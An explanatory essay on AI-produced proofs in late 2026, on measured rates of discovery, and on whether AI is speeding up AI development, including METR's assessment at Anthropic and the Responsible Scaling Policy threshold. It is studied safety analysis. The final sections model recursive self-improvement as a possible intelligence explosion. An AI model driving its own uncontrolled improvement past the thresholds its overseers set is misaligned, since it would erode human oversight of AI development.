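The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. The function encodes how the prime numbers are spaced. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that the release consisted of a four-page note and code for the proof checker Lean, with no paper. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

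A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been proven unable to accept a false proof.

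Understanding the proof is taking longer. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that further machine checks found no errors, and offers a guide for human readers. On 22 November the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen statements it did not prove. A shorter Lean version, with 76,000 lines instead of 17 million, appeared on 25 November and also passed Rubinstein's checks.

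The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. A famous problem asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Its agents took 88 hours, according to *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026), but they built on earlier human research, and people disagree about the credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the approach came from people, the proof shows that agents can carry out a very hard plan, but it is weaker evidence that they can think of one. The mathematician Terence Tao says that in November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup with no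 outside force.

The third problem is to find how quickly the work of multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) grows with n. The obvious method takes about n³ multiplications. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that it is at most about 2.81, and by 2024 researchers had lowered that bound to about 2.371. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

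Maier (2026) describes what happened next in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. On 2 October OpenAI released a machine-generated proof that 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable. Several mathematicians then proved the same bound in their own ways, and Shpilka (2026) wrote out a concrete version of the method in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 24 November OpenAI released a second proof, which shows that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4.

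The Lean version of the second proof covers the exponent but not methods that use division, which the paper includes. By 5 December an outside group had rebuilt the Lean proof, and two different checkers had accepted it, according to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026).

The result doesn't make computers faster. For matrices with 10,000 rows, lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 would cut the number of operations by a factor of about three if nothing else changed. But the exponent ignores fixed overheads, which tend to be far larger than a factor of three in methods of this kind.

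### What 372 out of 4,000 means

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to an unreleased model. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) breaks down the results and gives three different success rates.

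| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any solution or progress | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A complete Lean proof by 10 October | about 156 | 3.9% |

Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had reported a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement, far above any of these. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems in August, it did not say how many attempts had failed, as Willison (2026) noted in *1st August 2026*. The newsletter Understanding AI guessed that at most 1% to 5% of attempts had succeeded.

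The October rate measures how often one model produced something worth publishing on problems that OpenAI had picked. It doesn't give the chance of solving an open problem chosen at random, since nobody outside the company knows how the 4,000 problems compare with other open problems. It also isn't an upper limit, because longer attempts or teams of agents might have solved more. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

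Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that a typical result cost $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost the same, each success cost about eleven times as much, or $1,100 to $11,000, which is still very little for a problem that specialists had failed to solve.

The 372 results also aren't all separate achievements. One, on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, is a proof that no algorithm can always tell whether an equation has a solution in fractions. It depends on two other new results from the same release, so an error in either would invalidate it too. Another paper proved that the zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where the Riemann hypothesis rules them out. Six weeks later, Alpöge's proof covered the whole region. Counting both results as breakthroughs now would count that part of the region twice.

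OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day because of a sign error, and Leech and colleagues count 14 other proofs that needed repairs. None of the withdrawn papers had a Lean proof. A count made in the first week is therefore provisional for results without Lean proofs.

Correct results can also be hard to use. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even a good approximate answer is hard to compute. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "alien craziness". Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. He expects some of the ideas to become useful once people understand them, but hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs when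 he wrote.

### Counting against a fixed list

One way to avoid relying on OpenAI's choice of problems is to rank open problems first and then see which ones are solved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder ranked them by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four, so the recent annual rate is about 16 times the record.

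This is the best single number for the change in mathematics, because a company can't raise it by solving thousands of obscure problems. But papers may mention a problem often because it is old or easy to state, and a ranking by mentions doesn't account for how much follows from a solution. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) is meant to rank problems by importance, using language models to compare them in pairs. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's October release alone contained apparent proofs for 90 of those 500 problems. ProofAtlas makes clear that its ranking is the models' opinion, not a consensus of experts.

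A fixed list also runs out. At the recent pace, the other 68 problems would last about a year. The count is likely to fall well before then because the remaining problems are probably harder, but that would not mean AI had got worse.

Credit is another source of confusion. Until September 2026, Epoch AI credited AI with solving a problem in *Open Problems*, its benchmark of unsolved mathematics, only if the AI had worked completely on its own. Epoch changed the rule after people solved several problems by actively directing AI. Under the old rule, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have counted as human work.

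The baseline can also mislead. Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, many of them obscure, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Some had been solved years earlier, and their status changed only because someone found the old paper. A count of status changes would therefore include both new mathematics and the results of better literature searches.

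### Discovery rates outside mathematics

Individual announcements can't show whether discovery as a whole has sped up. METR's August 2026 study, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, therefore looked at how fast several kinds of discoveries were accumulating and whether the pace changed around January 2026. It counted all public discoveries, whether or not anyone credited AI with them.

The clearest rise was in software vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could exploit. The table compares disclosures in 2025 with those in the first part of 2026, scaled up to a full year.

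| Software | 2025 | 2026 to date | Yearly pace, compared with 2025 | Marked as found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

The AI labels leave most of the rise at Firefox and Microsoft unexplained, though the labels are probably incomplete. The extra flaws are also less serious on average. In cURL, a tool for transferring data, 12 of the 15 AI-labelled flaws had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. The company VulnCheck found that the number of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited grew by 10% in the first half of 2026, while the number of all reported vulnerabilities grew by 45%. Attacks may lag behind disclosure, since criminals often exploit a flaw months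 or years later.

METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but the acceleration was hard to measure. New preprints in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but a preprint does not necessarily contain a discovery. Several well-known lists of problems had too few solutions in any year to show a trend. AI had helped to solve three of the listed problems in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, which Alpöge and Claude Fable disproved with a counterexample. The OpenAI release and the Riemann proof came later, so the study's cautious conclusion about mathematics is out of date.

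The study also mentions "Anthropic's Riemann result", which is easy to mistake for the November proof but is earlier. It came from a project in which an Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, whereas a number theorist guided the approach in the November work.

METR followed seven optimisation records and found no clear acceleration in any. Two were contests to train small neural networks quickly, including the CIFAR-10 contest that Claude Fable 5 entered. The others were text compression, two measures of progress on a widely used class of planning problems, the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware, and the exponent of matrix multiplication. Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, and nobody had improved the compression record since October 2023.

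In one of the seven, the exponent fell by only 0.0024 between 2010 and 2024, but OpenAI's results have since cut it by about 0.12, or fifty times as much. The exponent has now reached its final value, so this series cannot improve again.

The exponent is the only one of the seven records that advances by mathematical proof. Improving Stockfish, for example, requires running the program to see whether it wins more games. The October result therefore fits with the surge in mathematics, but the study's finding about the other six records still needs an explanation.

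### Why some fields sped up and others didn't

Rapid discovery may require a quick, reliable test, but the optimisation records show that such a test isn't sufficient. A proof checker gives a definite answer, and someone who claims to have found a flaw in a program can often demonstrate it by breaking the program. The optimisation records are also easy to verify, since a CIFAR-10 run takes about two seconds and a compression program either produces a smaller file or doesn't.

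In an experimental science, the test itself can take weeks of laboratory work. *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (Stokes et al., 2020) describes a neural network trained to predict which molecules stop the bacterium *E. coli* from growing. The researchers tested its 99 most promising candidates in the laboratory, and 51 worked. One, named halicin, also cured infections in mice. The network made the search much shorter, but the researchers still needed experiments to separate the 51 successes from the 48 failures. AI played a much smaller role here than in the Navier–Stokes proof, because the network was a narrow prediction program and people chose the question and did the laboratory work.

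Spending could explain part of the difference. Anthropic has promised up to $100 million in model use for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and other companies have similar programmes. Yet OpenAI's October results took only a few hours of computing each. People have also spent heavily on the nanoGPT speedrun, one of the two training contests, but AI had received credit for just five contributions to it by August. The researcher Jerry Tworek, whom METR quotes, took some comfort from how little that spending had achieved. So spending on running models doesn't seem to be the main cause, though spending on training them might be, because AI companies can train models on mathematics and code with automatic rewards.

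Secrecy is a more plausible explanation for AI research than for the other fields. A company that finds a faster way to train models has good reason to keep it private, and METR notes that some companies also limit what their public models can do in AI research. The few disclosed gains include AlphaEvolve's 1% cut in Gemini's training time and a gain of more than 15% in how efficiently an OpenAI model generates text. But secrecy can't explain why Stockfish's progress didn't speed up, because its code is public and its contributors have little reason to hide improvements.

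The tasks may also differ in difficulty. Finding another flaw in a large program is easier than improving a design that experts have refined for years. Many of the Erdős problems had probably received little attention, so a new tool could solve many of them quickly. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because few problems had received more attention than the Riemann hypothesis.

Part of the difference may come from the way the records work. Each new vulnerability adds one to the total, however minor it is, while a new Stockfish version sets a record only if it beats every earlier one. Suppose that the quality of each attempt is random and the odds never improve. The expected number of records in n attempts is then

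1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

which is about 7.5 for 1,000 attempts and 9.8 for 10,000. Ten times as many attempts would produce ten times as many vulnerabilities but only two or three more records. A laboratory could therefore do far more optimisation research without much change in the record.

This argument applies to extra attempts of the same quality. If models were also producing much better ideas, records should start to fall faster, as the matrix exponent did. They had not done so by August, which is some evidence that AI's ideas in those fields were not yet much better than people's, at least in public. Several stronger models have come out since, so those six series are worth checking again.

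### From theorems to training methods

Proving theorems differs from inventing a better way to train an AI system, and people draw opposite conclusions from the results in mathematics.

Optimists can answer that both kinds of work need the same scarce ability to find approaches nobody has tried. The October proofs seem to contain such approaches. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique of his in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative". Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, so the model did not succeed mainly by searching for them, which would be a more mechanical skill. djbinder also found that counterexamples made up a smaller share of AI's results on the top 300 problems than of human results. If a model can connect distant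 parts of mathematics, it might also find a connection that improves training.

A sceptic would answer that mathematics leaves out the hardest parts of research. Each of the 4,000 problems had already been stated precisely, and a correct proof would clearly count as success. A researcher who wants a better training method has to decide what to try and what evidence would count. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is understanding, not theorems by themselves. On that view, AI has become extremely good at proving theorems, which isn't the part of mathematics most like open-ended research.

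Feedback is also less reliable in AI research than in mathematics. Once a model has proved a lemma (a smaller result on the way to a theorem), it can safely use that lemma in later steps, so a proof can run to thousands of steps without going wrong. A training experiment returns a noisy score, which can make a good idea look bad, and one misread experiment can send a research project in the wrong direction.

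The best evidence comes from models that have tried both kinds of work. An internal version of Astra solved OpenAI's ten long-standing problems in August, but GPT-6 Astra did not match the human training method in InnovationEval. Claude Fable helped disprove the Jacobian conjecture, but Fable 5 made no progress on Epoch's task. These comparisons favour the sceptics for now, but they are rough. Anthropic had limited Fable's abilities in AI research, and InnovationEval covers only one training method. OpenAI's model also failed on about nine in ten of the problems it tried, so one failure at AI research would not be surprising even if the model were equally good at both kinds of work.

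A fairer comparison would test one model on hundreds of questions about training methods and report every failure, as OpenAI did for mathematics. At a success rate of 9.3%, a model would have about a 61% chance of solving none of five questions, but less than a 1% chance of solving none of fifty. Such a test would be difficult to run because it would need so much computing. A proof attempt took a few hours of computing, whereas fifty projects with InnovationEval's budget would use 150,000 GPU-hours.

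## Measuring whether AI is speeding up AI development

Models might speed up a company's AI development by writing code, running experiments and finding mistakes while people choose what to try, even if no model can invent new training methods by itself. AI companies have the best evidence on whether this is happening, and they keep most of it private.

People discussing this evidence often confuse four quantities. One is uplift, which is how many times faster people work with AI than without it.

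| Quantity | Latest figure for Anthropic | Why it can rise without the next one rising |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | More than 80% | Checking the code may take as long as writing it would have |
| Uplift as staff report it | About 12, informally | People misjudge how much time they save |
| Uplift as an experiment measures it | No reliable public figure | Faster researchers may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments |
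| Pace of capability gains in new models | About 1.9 times the earlier pace | (last in the chain) |

Capability gains can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI's help, such as people inventing a better training method.

### Who writes the code

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, after four years with no change.

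These two figures don't fit together very well. If each engineer now produces eight times as much code as in 2024, and Claude writes exactly 80% of it, the other 20% is 1.6 times an engineer's whole output in 2024. People would be writing more code by hand than they did before Claude could help, which seems unlikely. Claude's true share may be closer to 90%, or other software may produce some of the rest.

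Lines of code are also an imperfect measure of work, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a model can write 50 lines where a careful engineer would write ten. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, still argues that the eightfold increase implies a large uplift. If a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, every economic model Kwa tried gives an uplift of more than two from coding agents alone. For example, if coding has a weight of one third in a researcher's output and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code doubles the output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. If each new line is worth half as much as an old one, the uplift falls to about 1.6. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

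Anthropic also publishes its models' results on internal tests. Claude succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited these figures, which came out days after Anthropic filed to go public. Even if they are accurate, Anthropic's real training runs won't become 52 times faster, because its engineers have presumably already tuned the code for those runs.

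OpenAI published its own data in September 2026 in a report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*. Willison (2026) describes a chart in the report that shows how quickly OpenAI's staff adopted coding agents during the year. But the chart would look much the same whether the agents saved people half their time or only a few minutes a day.

OpenAI has also published two scores on an index of self-improvement, 57.9% and 41.7%, but not the formula behind them. Outsiders therefore can't tell what a score of 100% would mean, or whether the 16-point gap comes from faster research or from better results on tests. Fortune (2026) reports that the company wants AI models to design and build the next generation with little human intervention, but nothing public shows that a score of 57.9% puts OpenAI more than halfway to that goal.

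### What staff report and what experiments find

People's estimates of how much AI helps them depend heavily on the question. In a May 2026 survey of AI use by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The speed gain is usually larger because people use AI for extra tasks that matter less. A researcher who makes a chart in five minutes instead of an hour has worked 12 times as fast, but might not have made the chart at all without AI. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. METR gives tentative reasons to doubt that the gains were as large as respondents reported.

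A single figure can also have several meanings. Anthropic associated its Mythos model with a fourfold gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be as happy without AI help as it is with AI, if its technical staff could do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post considers a gain of that size very unlikely. Since then, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's staff have informally estimated their uplift from internal models at about 12x, close to the roughly 10x she infers from the pace of capability gains.

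Anthropic's February 2026 risk report drew on a staff survey to argue that the company's models posed very little risk of automating research and causing a catastrophe. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse and badly framed, and earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence.

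An experiment can measure AI's effect on developers' speed without relying on their own guesses. Researchers give developers real tasks, randomly choose the ones on which AI is allowed, and compare the completion times. When METR did this in 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The tools have improved greatly since then, but a later experiment failed to produce a reliable estimate. METR (2026) explained that many developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the results would understate the average benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. Task times were also hard to measure when a developer had several agents working on different tasks at once. METR thinks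 AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it can't say by how much. As the tools become more useful, it will be even harder to find people willing to work without them.

### Why faster researchers don't mean equally fast progress

Even if an experiment reliably measured how much AI speeds up engineers' work, overall AI progress would speed up by less, because it depends on other things too. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast would make overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

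A simple model shows where the rest goes. It makes progress in algorithms proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

where R&D compute is the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Say that the faster engineering makes research labour as a whole 1.5 times as productive, since some of the work isn't engineering. With the same number of chips, algorithms then improve about 1.25 times as fast (1.5^0.55). Better algorithms are also only part of AI progress, because companies train each new model with more computing power and more data. If algorithms account for 70% of progress and everything else continues as before, the overall pace is 0.3 + 0.7 × 1.25, or about 1.17 times what it was.

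The pace of progress can also rise with little help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures of capability. For each measure, the researchers fitted a straight line and several curves to the earlier data, then checked which best predicted the later results, which they had held back. If an upward-bending curve predicts those results better than a straight line, progress has probably accelerated.

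Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, mainly in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers train these models by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest in subjects where a computer can check them. The first reasoning models came out in 2024, when agents were still too weak to do much AI research. So at least one large acceleration probably came from a new training method rather than automated research.

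### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of a single company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews with staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it gave the team free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

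Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and said they would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before. That wording omits the restriction to well-specified tasks and makes it sound as if METR measured how fast people work, when it was estimating how fast the models improve.

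The main public evidence is an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index is necessary because any one benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. AECI combines many benchmarks with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. In its standard form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

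1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and one that is two points more capable scores 88%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores.

Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be placed on one scale if other models were tested on the benchmarks used for each. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores connect the internal benchmarks to Epoch AI's public ones, so a score on Anthropic's index isn't directly comparable to one on the public index.

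To look for acceleration, an analyst plots the capability scores against time and fits two straight lines that meet at a bend. The slope ratio is the slope after the bend divided by the slope before it. For example, if the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by 19 points a year since, the ratio would be 1.9. That would mean the index now gains in one year what used to take almost two, not that the newest models are 1.9 times as capable or useful.

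| Estimate | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier figure, before the latest internal models | About 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across different ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers uncertainty from noisy data, but not from the choice of method. Some reasonable changes to the method give ratios as low as 1.1, well below the interval.

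Bot Mutiny reports that METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the rise since then look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case 1.4 might understate how much Anthropic has sped up.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that public models alone could suggest a single jump when Mythos came out, with the same rate of progress before and after it. That would differ from a lasting speedup, because a company can make one unusually good model without improving all its later models faster. Mowshowitz thinks newer, unreleased models rule this reading out, but the public can't check because those models' scores depend on private tests.

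The index also mostly covers the kind of work AI does best, because a benchmark needs questions with answers that someone can score. The agents in the shadow evaluations failed at a different kind of work, deciding what evidence a research question needed. So AECI could rise twice as fast without that judgement improving any faster than before.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic is now progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.18 times what it was. METR thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025.

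The simplest alternative explanation for the acceleration would be faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models themselves. Lorica reports that METR is confident this doesn't explain it. METR could check because Anthropic showed it how much compute each kind of training had used.

An example with invented numbers shows why the records could settle this. Suppose that the index rises by the same amount whenever effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, doubles. Suppose also that training compute used to grow fourfold each year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grew twelvefold. For the index to rise twice as fast, effective compute would have to grow 144-fold a year (12 × 12). If efficiency still grew only threefold, training compute would have to grow 48-fold, and that jump would be obvious in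 the company's records. If the records instead showed training compute growing at roughly the old rate, most of the acceleration must have come from something other than faster growth in training compute. The public can't make this check because it doesn't have the figures.

Compute could still explain much of the acceleration in another way, because Anthropic also needs chips for the experiments that produce better algorithms. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong reason to buy more chips for them, since they would otherwise have to wait to test their ideas. After allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

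The simple model from earlier, which Tadepalli also uses, makes this result plausible. If labour and R&D compute both quadruple, progress in algorithms becomes four times as fast, and labour accounts for 55% of that gain, measured in doublings. If the 80% that METR credits to AI includes the effect of the extra chips, AI's own share would be about 0.8 × 0.55, or 44%.

If the question is what would have happened without AI, METR could fairly reply that AI deserves some credit for the extra chips, because there would have been less reason to buy them. But self-sustaining acceleration, as Cunningham and colleagues define it, has to continue with no growth in computing hardware, so Tadepalli is right to count the chips separately when that is the question.

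The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments, suggesting that Anthropic may have begun to benefit from large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. On the public version of the index, OpenAI's progress became about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress did not speed up then, but it became about twice as fast in late 2025.

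This explanation relies on a cause that many people already accept for OpenAI's acceleration, and it accounts for why each company seems to have sped up only once. If coding agents were responsible, OpenAI should have sped up a second time, since its staff use them heavily too. But nostalgebraist calls the data sparse and noisy, and the public index leaves out OpenAI's unreleased models. METR's estimate of the acceleration rose when it included Anthropic's latest internal models, and including OpenAI's might likewise show a greater acceleration there.

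METR partly agrees, since it also thinks factors other than AI affected the acceleration in late 2025. The two accounts differ most on why the faster pace has continued. A one-time improvement in training could cause a lasting increase in the pace, so a year of fast progress doesn't by itself show that AI is the cause.

### What Anthropic removed

METR had evidence on this point, but Anthropic redacted much of it before publication, including, METR says, most of the evidence METR found most informative. Their agreement let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't already public, and let METR disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the missing material. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

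Cotra says the missing material includes METR's reasons for believing that AI causes most of the present acceleration. Mowshowitz says Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how METR concluded that nothing obvious would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

The redactions affect some findings more than others. Anyone can use the public index to check whether Anthropic's released models have improved faster, and nostalgebraist, who doubts METR's explanation, finds that they have. Accepting the 80% figure requires much more trust in METR's judgement. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Publishing the full report might therefore persuade more readers, but it probably wouldn't end the disagreement.

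As a company about to sell shares, Anthropic may want investors to think that its research is speeding up, but it may also want to avoid announcing that it has crossed a safety threshold. METR's access reduces the risk that Anthropic will overstate or understate the speedup, even though the public can see only part of what METR saw.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026, it has two conditions:

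1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The increase is plausibly the result of AI automating that research, rather than of faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were too easy to show further improvements.

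The private version of the report, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, says that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

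METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which METR describes as an early warning. In early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its S-1, which companies file before selling shares to the public in the United States. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

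The wording of the policy supports Cotra. Anthropic only has to expect a doubling, not to have measured one, and the link to AI only has to be plausible. The estimate is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true value could easily be above two. The baseline may also be too high. METR compared recent progress with a period that lasted until October 2025, by which time Claude was already writing code at Anthropic. If AI was already speeding up research during that period, the pace before AI contributed much was slower than the baseline, and the current pace is a larger multiple of that earlier pace.

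On the other side, the policy refers to overall capabilities, but AECI mostly measures tasks with clear answers. The estimate that includes all developers' models is only 1.4. If Tadepalli is right about R&D compute, the second condition is in doubt too, since more than half of the acceleration would come from causes other than AI.

The evidence can't distinguish an acceleration of 1.9 from one of 2.1, so whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends on how sure it has to be. If it needs proof, it hasn't crossed the threshold. But an early warning should come before proof, and the policy requires only a judgment about what Anthropic expects and what is plausible. By that standard, Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold by the time it filed its S-1.

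## Working out whether the gains compound

METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to. This could be a one-time change to a faster but steady pace, or an early stage of a process in which each improvement brings the next one sooner. Economic models of research distinguish between these possibilities, and the simplest model depends on a single number.

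### A model of research

Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms. A doubles if researchers learn to train an equally good model with half the computing power. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen about 700-fold by 2026. By that measure, A grew about 2.5-fold a year.

The growth rate of A depends on research labour (L), on computing power for experiments (E), and on how much harder new ideas become as A rises:

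growth rate of A = constant × L^a × E^b ÷ A^h

With a = 0.55, for example, doubling the labour makes A grow about 1.46 times as fast. The exponent h measures diminishing returns. If h = 1, each doubling of A halves the rate at which the same researchers with the same chips make progress. The economist Charles Jones introduced a model of this kind in 1995. Later research found that steady growth in industries from farming to semiconductors takes an ever larger research effort.

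A company can hire human researchers only so fast. But if AI does all the research, L is the number of AI copies that the company's chips can run, and the chips can run twice as many once each copy needs half the computing. L then rises in proportion to A. With the number of chips fixed, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(a − h). Multiplying by A gives the improvement per unit of time, and writing φ (phi) for a − h gives

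dA/dt ∝ A^(1+φ)

φ is the percentage by which the growth rate changes when A rises by 1%. Every improvement adds to the AI workforce but leaves fewer easy ideas to find. Progress speeds up (φ is positive) if the larger workforce has the bigger effect, and slows down (φ is negative) if the shortage of easy ideas does.

This version counts copies of the AI and ignores how intelligent each one is. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) therefore calls it a model of a labour explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

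### What a small difference in φ does

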